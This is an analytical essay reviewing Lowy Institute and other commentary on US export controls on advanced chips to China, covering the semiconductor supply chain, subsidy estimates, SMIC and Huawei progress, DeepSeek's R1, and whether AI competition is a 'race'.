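# The Lowy Institute on US–China competition in AI and semiconductors

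## The Lowy Institute and the chip supply chain

The Lowy Institute is a foreign policy think tank in Sydney. Sir Frank Lowy, the businessman behind the Westfield shopping centres, founded it in 2003 to study world affairs from an Australian perspective, with a focus on Asia and the Pacific. Since October 2022, when the United States cut China off from the most capable computer chips, the Institute has followed their contest over chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Training and running a large AI model takes a lot of processing power, or compute, and only a handful of companies can make the advanced chips that supply it. None of those companies is Australian, but Australia is an American ally that sells a lot to China, which partly explains why the Institute writes about the lithography machines used to make chips.

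### What the Institute publishes

The Lowy Institute calls itself independent and non-partisan, though some Australian commentators place it on the centre-right. It takes no institutional position on chips or AI, so a phrase like "Lowy argues" is nearly always a mistake. The arguments it publishes are those of named authors, and other Lowy authors may well disagree with them.

The longer research papers appear as Lowy Institute Analyses, which the Institute defines as short papers on recent international trends and their policy implications, though *Chips, subsidies, security, and great power competition* (Edwards 2023) is more than thirty pages long. Its numbered notes let readers trace claims to their sources. These are worth checking because some of the evidence on what Chinese factories could make came from technology news sites. According to a notice at the front, the author is responsible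 for the views expressed, which are not necessarily the Institute's.

*The Interpreter*, the Institute's online magazine, publishes much lighter articles. According to the Lowy Institute's *Write for The Interpreter* page, the editors accept drafts of up to 850 words from staff and outside writers, and want them to read like opinion pieces. They ask for hyperlinks where a claim needs support and don't allow footnotes. The Lowy Institute's *Terms of Use & Content Supply Terms* state that contributors' opinions are "theirs alone" and that the Institute does not guarantee the accuracy of everything on the site. An *Interpreter* article is good evidence of what an informed person thought when it was published. For a production figure, or a claim about what a Chinese factory can do, it is about as reliable as the source it links to.

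The Asia Power Index ranks countries and bears on chips only indirectly. According to the Lowy Institute's *What is Power?* page, researchers score 27 countries on 131 indicators, group the scores into eight measures such as military capability and cultural influence, and combine these using weights chosen by the Institute's own experts. Technology is one of four parts of "economic capability", which has a weight of 17.5 per cent. It covers supercomputers and high-tech exports, but also labour productivity, research spending and renewable energy. If the four parts counted equally, technology as a whole would make up little more than 4 per cent of a country's total. So a shift in the ranking (CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) covers the latest edition) is almost no evidence of who is ahead in chips. The Institute put the Index through peer review, fact-checking and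 a limited check of its spreadsheets by the accounting firm PwC, which is much more scrutiny than the magazine's guidelines describe.

Lowy's founding gift paid for the early years and his family still makes a large annual donation, but by the Institute's twentieth anniversary outside grants and corporate support made up more than half of its funding, according to the Lowy Institute's *Celebrating 20 Years*. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade pays for several projects, including the Indo-Pacific Development Centre, the Institute's unit for the economics of developing countries in the region. *Navigating the storm* (Rajah, Albayrak and Walker 2025), written for the Centre, covers how Southeast Asia was coping with US tariffs and a surge of Chinese exports. Unlike Edwards's disclaimer, its disclaimer separates the authors' views from the Australian government's as well as the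 Institute's.

The Lowy Institute's *Funding support* page argues that having diverse funders prevents any single person, government or entity from influencing its research. This argument is reasonable for the Institute as a whole but weaker for its Indo-Pacific Development Centre. The Lowy Institute's *Indo-Pacific Development Centre* page records that one ministry has backed the Centre with multi-year funding. This does not show that the money influenced the Centre's conclusions, but the Australian government has an obvious interest in how Southeast Asia handles the rivalry between the US and China, and readers of the Centre's papers should know that it helps pay for them.

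### One AI chip, from design to packaging

The United States no longer lets China buy some of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs these chips with specialised software. Synopsys and Cadence (both American) and Siemens EDA (German and American) lead the market for that software. Nvidia sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs in factories known as fabs.

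At the fab, machines coat a thin silicon wafer, shine ultraviolet light on it to transfer the design's pattern, and etch the pattern to form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. One wafer can hold hundreds of circuits, with billions of transistors in total. The process takes thousands of steps and can last two months, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023).

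The industry labels each generation of this manufacturing with a process node, such as "7-nanometre". Edwards explains that the number once described the distance between transistors, but people now use it more loosely. It no longer measures a specific feature of the chip, but smaller numbers still indicate newer generations, so 5-nanometre is newer than 7-nanometre, which is newer than 14-nanometre.

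Making chips with smaller nanometre numbers depends above all on lithography, the step that uses light to print the chip's pattern. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a much shorter wavelength, so they can print finer detail in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

A fab without EUV can still make some advanced chips through multi-patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another with DUV. *Where the Chips Fall*, which Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares this to building up a detailed picture from several crude stencils. TSMC used DUV for its early 7-nanometre production. A ban on EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips harder to produce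 without putting all of them out of reach, and much of the later argument about export controls is about how much harder.

Edwards overstates the case when he writes that the United States makes neither advanced chips nor the equipment for making them. The equipment claim is true of lithography machines but not of much else in the fab. Harithas and Schumacher list the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials among the leading makers of other process tools, KLA for inspection equipment, and Cymer for the light sources that lithography needs. Edwards himself quotes the CSIS analyst Gregory Allen, who said that every chip factory on Earth depends on American equipment. The US government's legal reach over foreign factories rests on this dependence.

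In May 2023, Edwards put Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity at 90 per cent, with Samsung of South Korea holding much of the remainder. Similar figures are common, but they refer to slightly different things. Stimson Center's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain* gives TSMC alone 92 per cent of "leading-edge" chips. Also in May 2023, the research firm TrendForce put Taiwanese contract chipmakers' share of the market for 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre chips at 80 per cent and expected it to fall to 66 per cent by 2026, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

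The higher figure has barely moved since. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) still puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (which compute rather than store data) are physically made in Taiwan. These figures don't refute TrendForce's, because what counts as "most advanced" keeps changing. Taiwan could keep nearly all of the newest node while other countries take a growing share of 7-nanometre work. Anyone quoting the 90 per cent figure should probably specify which chips it covers.

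The US semiconductor industry's trade body, SIA, forecasts in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) that the American share of advanced logic capacity will rise from zero in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2032. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reports that, according to SIA's data, Taiwan would still lead with 47 per cent of chips below 10 nanometres.

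These shares all refer to a small part of the world's chipmaking. According to the Hoover Institution, nodes below 10 nanometres made up less than 5 per cent of global capacity in 2019. Across all types of chips, China made 16 per cent of the world's supply and the United States made 14 per cent, according to Edwards's 2023 figures. Most products work well with older chips, but large AI models need the newest ones in large quantities.

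After TSMC finishes the wafer, the last stage is assembly, testing and packaging, in which the wafer is cut into individual chips that are checked and sealed in protective casings. In the Lowy Institute's *Between the superpowers*, Walker (2026) puts this stage at perhaps as little as 6 per cent of the chain's value. China does more of this work than any other country, and Walker ranks Malaysia second, with 13 per cent of global testing and packaging. The SIA gives the two largest shares to mainland China and Taiwan, so the two rankings are presumably based on different measures.

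AI processors need complex packaging because they must be closely connected to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Three companies supplied that memory in 2023: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The most complex packaging is still done in Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to Walker, and most of the work done in Southeast Asia is simpler.

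### How US rules reach a factory in Taiwan

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The United States can apply them more easily to goods within its borders than to the chips and lithography machines in question, because the chips are made in Taiwan and the machines in the Netherlands.

In 2019 the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. Since that year the Dutch government has used its own authority to refuse ASML a licence to export EUV machines there, but has left DUV machines on sale. Washington's own measures in this period targeted particular companies. It restricted the telecoms firm Huawei in 2019, citing evasion of sanctions on Iran, and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, citing support for China's military modernisation.

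The rule that the US Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022 was far broader. It required a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain equipment for making such chips, along with the associated software and technology. Harithas and Schumacher give the main thresholds. The threshold for chips combined total processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the limit for that speed was 600 gigabytes per second. The threshold for factories making logic chips was the 14/16-nanometre generation.

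The department used a foreign-direct-product rule to reach goods made abroad. Suppose a Chinese company designs its own AI processor and hires TSMC to make it. Even though no American firm is a party to the deal, US law treats the chip much like an export from the United States if it is the "direct product" of specified American software or technology, or is made with equipment that is itself such a product. TSMC then needs a US licence to ship the chip to China, and officials review the application with a presumption of refusal. According to the *American Journal of International Law* account, all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, so in practice the rule can reach nearly all of them. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would also risk losing its own supply of American tools, spare parts and software updates.

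A second provision barred "US persons", meaning companies as well as individuals, from supporting the development or production of certain chips in China without a licence from the department. "Support" included servicing equipment. Over the following weeks, many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

The scheme was vulnerable because ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron could in principle develop equipment free of American technology and legally sell it to China. Washington therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls, and both had reportedly agreed to do so by December 2022. It also made exceptions for friendly foreign chipmakers, granting one-year licences to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all operate in China.

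The department's stated reason was that China's armed forces and police could use advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, develop autonomous military systems, design nuclear and other weapons, and surveil citizens. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader rationale three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

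Edwards, who thought China would in time find ways round the ban, reported that journalists and Washington analysts saw stopping China's advance in AI as the broader purpose behind the official one. The two purposes are close, since the text of the rule names AI as a means to the military and surveillance uses it lists. It leaves open whether Washington would have objected to a Chinese AI industry without such uses. The same chips serve AI with and without those uses, so the controls could hardly have restricted only one.

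## The October 2022 chip ban and the first Lowy assessments

*The chips are down for China* (2022) makes the boldest early prediction about the ban of any article on the Lowy Institute's website. Alan Dupont, a Nonresident Fellow at the Institute, wrote it for The Australian, and the Institute republished it, dating it 25 November 2022. The line under the headline describes the restrictions as "set to kneecap China". Dupont is a little more careful in the article itself, where he writes that they aim to kneecap China's technology sector, calls them a major blow, and adds that it "remains to be seen" how well Washington can enforce them.

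Dupont's main reason was that China relied heavily on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, and its own fabs ran on American equipment and technology. He put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 14 nanometres, when TSMC and Samsung had reached 5 and 3. Because advanced chips run the supercomputers and AI systems used in fields from medical imaging to robotics, he expected the damage to spread well beyond the chip industry. He also had a precedent in Huawei, an earlier target of US restrictions, whose sales fell 30 per cent in 2021. If Washington enforced the ban, he thought, it would cripple China's ability to make "the high-end computer chips that power modern weapons".

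Two of these points were shaky even then. Journalists had been reporting since July 2022 that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, and most weapons in service use much older chips than the ones Washington banned. The Huawei precedent is better evidence, though one company's losses are a limited guide to the effect on a whole country's industry.

A month before Dupont wrote, James Laurenceson (2022), director of the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, had described the ban in *The Interpreter* as a policy of containment. Dupont understood it in much the same way. Both cited Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thought the "restrictionists" had won the argument inside the Biden administration, and both expected controls to spread to biotechnology, manufacturing and finance. But Dupont thought China had brought the ban on itself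 by stealing American intellectual property and hiding its subsidies, and he wanted Australia to pool its technology with the United States and Britain through the AUKUS defence pact. Laurenceson argued, in effect, that whatever slowed China's growth would slow Australia's too.

Laurenceson also doubted that the ban could preserve American primacy. Chinese income per person was less than a third of the American level. If domestic reforms raised it to nearly half, China's much larger population would give it about twice the economic weight of the United States, with or without a strong AI industry. This depends on a lot of growth that hasn't happened yet. Edwards, writing seven months later, thought it "not at all certain" that China's economy would even overtake America's.

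### Why Edwards expected China to get round the ban

John Edwards is an economist who sat on the board of Australia's central bank from 2011 to 2016. His May 2023 Analysis is the Institute's first long treatment of the ban, and he is much more sceptical than Dupont that the ban would work.

Edwards starts his argument with Washington's need for help. To keep advanced chips from China, it had to stop TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea from making them for Chinese customers. It also had to stop ASML in the Netherlands, and Japanese toolmakers if they caught up, from selling China the machines to make them. He points out that this meant asking these companies to give up revenue.

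Edwards thought allies would help with security but might balk at measures that protected American industries or merely slowed China's growth. Thierry Breton, a European Union official, had told a Washington audience in January 2023 that action "should be limited to what is necessary from a security point of view". The United States had imposed the controls without any other country's support, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023). By the time Edwards published, though, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict some machines, and the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had moved closer to the American position. Edwards reports both developments but doubts that the Dutch and Japanese had accepted everything Washington wanted. These shifts suggest that allies were less reluctant than his argument implies.

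Edwards also argues that China had already passed the point where the ban was supposed to hold it. He cites press reports that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, news that "blindsided" many in Washington, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. SMIC could make them with DUV machines, which ASML could still ship to China. Gregory Allen, the CSIS analyst, confirmed the reports in late 2023, telling The Wire China that SMIC had been able to produce 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, with equipment it installed before the ban.

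Edwards adds that Chinese companies could now design very advanced chips. His example is the BR100, a processor with 77 billion transistors from the Shanghai start-up Biren, which one technology site considered comparable to the best American chips for machine learning. He infers that the remaining obstacle was the machines from ASML. This is too quick. Allen's original analysis of the ban, CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, describes four "chokeholds":

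- finished AI chips
- the software for designing them
- American equipment for making them
- the American components that a Chinese equipment industry would need

A Chinese replacement for ASML's machines would have left most of these in place. Foreign fabs were closed to Chinese designers of high-end AI chips, so even good designs were of little use without a good Chinese fab to make them.

Edwards quotes ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who expected China to develop its own machines eventually. Edwards also suggests that chips may have few big improvements left, which would make it easier for China to catch up.

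Finally, Edwards points out that the United States and its allies had restricted sales of weapons and sensitive technology to China for decades, yet China developed nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and satellites. He regards export denial as rare in trade competition and rarely successful, and gives the example of Australia's ban on exporting merino rams, which lasted from 1929 to the late 1970s.

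The missile comparison seems to me the weakest part of Edwards's case. It shows that denial seldom works forever, but a delay of several years could be worth a lot to Washington if AI is advancing quickly. The economics also differ, because a government can pay almost any price for a small arsenal of missiles, while AI companies need chips in bulk at a cost that lets them compete. Edwards himself cites an estimate that China would need 30,000 of the banned Nvidia chips to commercialise a model comparable to the one behind ChatGPT.

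### Allen's forecast of a freeze

The opposing forecast in Edwards's paper comes from Allen, who told the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in January 2023 that Washington was "freezing the state of AI in the year 2022 for China". The rules set a fixed performance limit on the chips that China could buy. As chips elsewhere improved, that limit would fall further behind, and Chinese AI research would "slowly but surely" become less relevant.

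The second part concerns China's own fabs. Allen said Washington meant to put the most advanced of them out of business by cutting off their American spare parts and software updates. The new policy tried to reverse China's progress, which earlier US policy had only tried to slow.

Edwards asks whether the ban would "permanently freeze" China's chip industry, "as Allen predicts", but the passages he quotes from Allen don't go quite that far. They mostly describe what the policy was designed to do. In his CSIS analysis, Allen allowed that the existing fabs might somehow keep producing, and noted that China had been stockpiling equipment, though the effects were not yet clear. The two men disagree more about whether China's fabs could keep going without American support in the meantime than about whether China could ever catch up. Within a year, Allen conceded to The Wire China that SMIC had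 kept its fab running and even made progress, although his *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) still described the company as stuck at 7 nanometres.

### How much China subsidises its industry

Edwards writes about subsidies as well as the export controls, and treats the two as arms of a single American industrial policy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides US$39 billion in subsidies for new chip factories. Working out who subsidises more is very difficult.

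Evenett and Fritz (2021), in *Subsidies & Market Access*, a report for the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, estimated that Chinese subsidies reached US$29 billion in 2020. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022), in *Red Ink*, a CSIS study funded by the US State Department, put them at US$248 billion for 2019. Edwards calls the second figure more than eight times the first, which is correct but compares different years. He also gives a 2019 total of US$361 billion for China, the United States and the European Union. Subtracting his American and European figures leaves about US$25 billion for China, which would make the CSIS estimate nearly ten times as large.

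The low estimate covers only the subsidies that publicly listed companies report. DiPippo and colleagues started with the same kind of filings, which gave them US$41 billion, then added several other kinds of support. With Edwards's figures, the total breaks down as follows.

| Component, 2019 | US$ billion | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies | 53.8 | Listed firms' reports, scaled up by revenue to cover unlisted state-owned firms |
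| Tax concessions and refunds | 54.7 | Listed firms' reports, scaled up in the same way |
| Cheap credit | 73.6 | State-owned firms' debts, multiplied by an assumed discount of 0.5 percentage points on bank loans and 1.4 on bonds |
| Everything else | 65.6 | Mainly research support, state investment funds, cheap land and an allowance for state-owned firms' unpaid bills |
| Total | 247.7 | |

Scaling up the estimate of direct subsidies to cover unlisted state firms added about US$20 billion. That addition, the tax concessions and the cheap credit account for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two estimates.

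Edwards objects to all three. On whether unlisted state firms receive as much as listed ones, he writes, "I don't know, and CSIS does not know." On tax, he points out that China, like most countries, charges a consumption tax and refunds it to exporters. Only the United States treats these refunds as subsidies, and he couldn't tell whether the CSIS figure included them. On credit, he argues that state firms borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to back them, so the low rate is a market rate. He notes that big American mortgage lenders have the same advantage.

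The tax objection is good. The credit objection is weaker, because a company that borrows cheaply because lenders expect the state to rescue it is getting something valuable from the state, whoever sets the rate. The assumed discount on loans is also fairly small. According to DiPippo and colleagues, private firms in China have paid about 2 percentage points more in interest than state firms since 2008.

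Their estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out direct subsidies to unlisted private firms. The Wire China reported in September 2022 that Kennedy, one of the three, had later changed some assumptions and reached about US$700 billion a year, or 4.9 per cent of China's GDP. Edwards doesn't mention this revision.

Which country subsidised its industry more depends on the estimate used for China. Under the lower estimate, the United States spent two and a half times as much as China, while under the CSIS estimate, China spent more than twice as much as the United States. The first comparison is hardly fair, because it compares the subsidies reported by listed companies in China with the International Monetary Fund's figures for all US government subsidies to companies. Later evidence also supports the second ranking. According to Agence Europe's *Latest report by OECD points finger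 at China's massive subsidies for industry*, the OECD found that Chinese companies received on average three to eight times more support than competitors elsewhere between 2005 and 2024.

Edwards's own calculation for the chip industry contains an error. He quotes an OECD finding that six firms, four of them Chinese, together received between US$5 billion and US$15 billion in cheap equity, but he assumes US$15 billion for each of the four Chinese firms, or US$60 billion over five years. He compares this with the US$52 billion in the new American law and concludes that the United States "has caught up" on subsidies for advanced technology.

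A later count does not support this. Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* puts total subsidies from 2014 to 2023 at US$142 billion for China and US$39 billion for the United States. The American figure matches the factory subsidies in the 2022 law, so presumably nearly all of it came at the end of the period. The United States may have matched China's spending for a few years, but it still had to make up for a decade of Chinese subsidies.

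### Was the security rationale incidental?

Edwards concludes that the national security rationale for the technology contest is "incidental to its commercial implications". He has good evidence that companies develop AI and advanced chips mainly for commercial markets, and that military uses are a small part of the total. Most weapons use older chips that China already makes in quantity. Asia Times cites a 2022 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that China's military systems rely on chips that the controls don't cover.

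None of this establishes why Washington imposed the ban. Edwards quotes Ryan Hass, a former White House official, who wrote that American policymakers had privately admitted wanting to slow China's rise, but Hass was describing the Trump administration's trade war, in a book published the year before the ban. Sullivan's wish for "as large of a lead as possible" is better evidence of a broad motive, though a government might want such a lead for military as well as commercial reasons.

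In his CSIS analysis, Allen explains why a government worried only about China's armed forces might still ban commercial sales. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China tries to make its best commercial AI technology available to the military. Washington had already tried a narrower ban in 2015, when it stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university built new supercomputers with them.

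The design of the 2022 rule also fits a security motive. Its limit on data exchange still allowed sales of powerful chips of the kind used in game consoles. Allen estimated that the affected chips made up about one per cent of the world semiconductor market. The ban hurt Nvidia, which by one estimate made 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. A government that mainly wanted to protect its chipmakers would have been unlikely to restrict Nvidia's sales first, although it might have accepted the loss to hold back Chinese AI companies. The evidence supports Edwards's view that the commercial effects would be large, but it doesn't show that security was incidental.

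Edwards's other premise is that "no decisive superweapon" is in prospect, and that the major powers already have one in nuclear weapons. He wrote a history of the American MX missile called *Superweapon*, but here he asserts the point without arguing for it. Dupont, by contrast, thought AI systems that predict an enemy's next move in near real time could be decisive in battle. CISAC's *The 'Tech War' With China Is More of a Great Race*, an interview from a Stanford security centre, opens by likening AI and quantum computing to nuclear weapons in the first cold war.

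Neither source identifies a superweapon, so Edwards may have been right about what was visible in 2023. But that is not enough to support his conclusion, because AI could matter a great deal in war without producing a single decisive weapon. Edwards himself lists its uses in cyberattacks, surveillance and guided weapons. In *Written Testimony* to a US commission on China, Allen (2023) reported that Chinese military leaders saw AI-enabled warfare as a revolution in military technology. If American officials thought the same, their security motive could have been sincere even if both sides were wrong about AI.

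### Edwards's advice to Australia

Edwards wants Australia to accept American views on controlling "strictly military" products and technologies, and to resist pressure to extend the controls to new commercial ones. His reasoning is mostly economic. Australia can't match the great powers' subsidies, but it benefits when they spend heavily on new technology, as long as it can buy the results from all of them. If it could buy advanced American products only by giving up Chinese ones, it would have fewer choices and would help split the world economy into blocs.

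Edwards had reason to expect pressure. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, said he "would put down money on that" when asked about further restrictions in areas such as biotechnology, quantum computing and AI software. In *Small powers caught in the US–China chips competition*, a shorter version of his argument for East Asia Forum, Edwards saw signs that Australia was already being drawn in, in the minerals pact it signed with the United States in May 2023. In the same article, he described the contest as "essentially a commercial competition on the US side".

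The most immediate risk Edwards identified was to research. Australia's foreign affairs department ranked Australians third among contributors to Chinese research publications, and counted "literally thousands of partnerships" in fields including agriculture and medicine. Edwards thought joining the American effort might mean ending partnerships in AI, and that the controls might also affect joint work on supercomputing. Ikonomou reported in *Tech competition could hamper Australian economy* that wider controls could mean ending "thousands of partnerships". This is a stronger claim than Edwards made, because the thousands are the total across all fields and he considered only some of them at risk.

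The advice is easiest to follow for goods such as missile parts, whose military purpose is obvious. It is much less helpful for AI, which Edwards, following the Washington analyst Paul Scharre, compares to electricity. He never says whether an advanced AI chip counts as military or commercial, and the Intel case suggests that a seller can't determine this just by knowing the first buyer. Laurenceson is no more specific when he recommends a position that takes China's security challenge seriously but stays distinct from American containment. Neither offers much guidance to an Australian university deciding whether to continue a joint machine-learning project with a Chinese laboratory.

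## Whether export controls held back Chinese AI, 2023–2026

In August 2023, ten months after the chip ban, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. The ban was supposed to hold Chinese factories at the 14/16-nanometre generation, so the phone looked like proof that the ban had failed. US officials responded that they had no evidence SMIC could make such chips at scale.

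In 2024 the Lowy Institute's *The Interpreter* published an article on whether the controls had made China's chip industry more innovative. Chinese chipmakers were reportedly planning to make 5-nanometre chips that year, which would put them one generation behind the world's best.

The phone is poor evidence that the ban spurred innovation. SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, three months before the ban. Earlier American measures against Huawei and SMIC, and the loss of access to EUV machines, may have pushed the two companies along. But SMIC used multi-patterning on imported DUV machines, as TSMC had done before. By the article's own account, China's progress below 10 nanometres depended entirely on foreign equipment and design software, and Chinese efforts to build lithography machines had fallen short.

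### Making a chip and making it in volume

Processing a wafer costs a fab about the same whether or not the chips on it work, so the cost of each good chip depends on the yield, the share of chips that work. Multi-patterning adds steps, and each step can ruin more chips. According to the 2024 article, SMIC was likely to reach 5 nanometres by accepting a low yield, but 3 nanometres on DUV machines might be impractical.

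Manufacturing flaws reduce the yield of AI chips much more than that of phone chips, because AI chips are bigger. Suppose a process leaves an average of one randomly placed flaw per four square centimetres of wafer, and any flaw ruins the chip it lands on. A phone chip of one square centimetre would survive about 78 per cent of the time, and an AI chip of seven square centimetres only about 17 per cent of the time. Real yields are higher because designers can build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Even so, a company that can mass-produce phone chips may struggle to make enough AI chips for a data centre.

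The article argues that cost matters less when the political stakes are high, and China was willing to pay. Its state chip fund, the "Big Fund", raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in 2019, and set a target of 300 billion for a third round in 2023. Money can cover the losses on an expensive phone chip, but it is less help with a shortage, because every low-yield wafer also takes up time on machines that China has to import.

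Later evidence mostly supports the doubts about volume. Allen still described SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres in 2025, so the 5-nanometre plans had slipped. In December that year TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that Huawei's newest phone chip used an improved SMIC process that still fell short of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, so his figure is best treated as one government's estimate.

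### DeepSeek and the cost of R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model that anyone could download. A Lowy Institute article the next month reported that it rivalled OpenAI's models at a fraction of the cost, and that America's Nasdaq share index fell 3.1 per cent in response. Critics of the export controls took R1 as evidence that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The article gives their argument some weight and notes that China could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

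It reports a cost of US$6 million, alongside other estimates as high as US$1 billion. The low figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put that run at about US$5.6 million in rented computing time, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Estimates near a billion presumably count the company's whole stock of chips.

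According to the same technical report, DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, slowing its exchange of data with other chips to stay under the limit in the October 2022 rule. The chip was legal to sell to China for a year, until Washington dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023 and judged chips on processing power instead. DeepSeek's success shows that the first version of the ban still allowed sales of good American chips to China, but it is much weaker evidence of what a Chinese company could do with Chinese chips.

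DeepSeek later tried Chinese chips, but the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that its attempt to train a model on Huawei's processors had failed.

Scarcity probably did encourage efficiency. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American companies with far more compute could adopt them too. Efficiency of this kind closes the gap only if the side with more chips runs out of useful ways to use them. American plans at the time suggest that nobody there expected this to happen. The Stargate Project, which the Trump administration unveiled that January, was a US$500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. The Lowy Institute article cites this alongside a projection that China would invest more than 10 trillion yuan (US$1.4 trillion) in technology in general by 2030, so the two figures don't show who was spending more on AI.

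### Washington starts selling again

The controls also loosened in 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that it had designed to meet the 2023 limits. By August the administration had let Nvidia and its American rival AMD resume sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

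Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips contained a hidden means of tracking or control, which Nvidia denied. An August commentary from UTS (2025), the Sydney university where Laurenceson works, argued that the truth of the charge mattered less than the signal it sent. It predicted that China would keep American chips out of government and defence purchases while pushing harder for a complete domestic supply.

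This makes the effect of the controls harder to measure from 2025 onwards. A Chinese laboratory may lack Nvidia chips because Washington blocked the sale or because Beijing discouraged the purchase. If Beijing turns away chips it could buy, it presumably sees depending on them as a bigger danger than going without them, which is a drawback of the controls that Edwards would have recognised.

### Whether AI is a "race"

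How much Washington gains by delaying Chinese AI depends on what happens to the country that comes second. Sam Roggeveen, director of the Lowy Institute's International Security Program, discussed this in the Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* in January 2026. He had never found the race metaphor satisfactory because it implies a finish line and a winner who gains a decisive edge.

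His article relies on an annual letter by Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang traces the race metaphor to the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Wang writes that a superintelligent system might provide one by crippling an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself so quickly that the laboratory or state controlling it gained a scientific lead that nobody could close.

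Wang doubts both. He thinks China is behind the United States "but not by years", so Chinese laboratories would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones, much as other countries built atomic bombs after the United States did. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which includes getting companies and workers to use the technology.

Roggeveen replies that the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. It mattered enormously who built it first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. He therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses even nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle or only competing for advantage. Edwards had simply asserted in 2023 that no such weapon was in prospect,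 whereas Roggeveen leaves the possibility open.

Wang reports the belief that an AI system might need only weeks or hours to become superintelligent once it passes some threshold. If that is right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, even though China isn't years behind. His reply works only if an advantage takes time to use, and he partly admits this by making an exception for one that is "decisive immediately". So people who expect very fast self-improvement have a reason to value export controls that cause even a short delay. For everyone else, a short delay is worth roughly what American companies earn from it while it lasts.

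Wang also warns that China might do better once compute stops being the main constraint. Electricity is the obvious example. Fortune (2026) quotes the energy analyst David Fishman, who says China's generating capacity always exceeds its needs by at least 80 per cent, while decades of underinvestment have left the American grid short of capacity. Cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work, but it doesn't help a laboratory that can't get enough chips.

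Brookings, a Washington think tank, also finds that describing the competition as a race obscures differences between the two countries' aims. It puts the United States ahead in large models and in agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and China ahead in "physical AI" such as robots. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the newsletter CIW's summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Most of those robots don't need the chips that Washington restricts for training large models, so the controls have little effect on this part of the competition.

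### Public enthusiasm as an advantage

Public opinion might also matter if widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. A KPMG survey found that 69 per cent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, and several commentators consider this a Chinese strength. The Lowy Institute's *The AI “enthusiasm” gap is a dangerous misnomer*, from October 2026, argues that calling this a "gap" encourages Americans to catch up by giving up their own debate about regulation.

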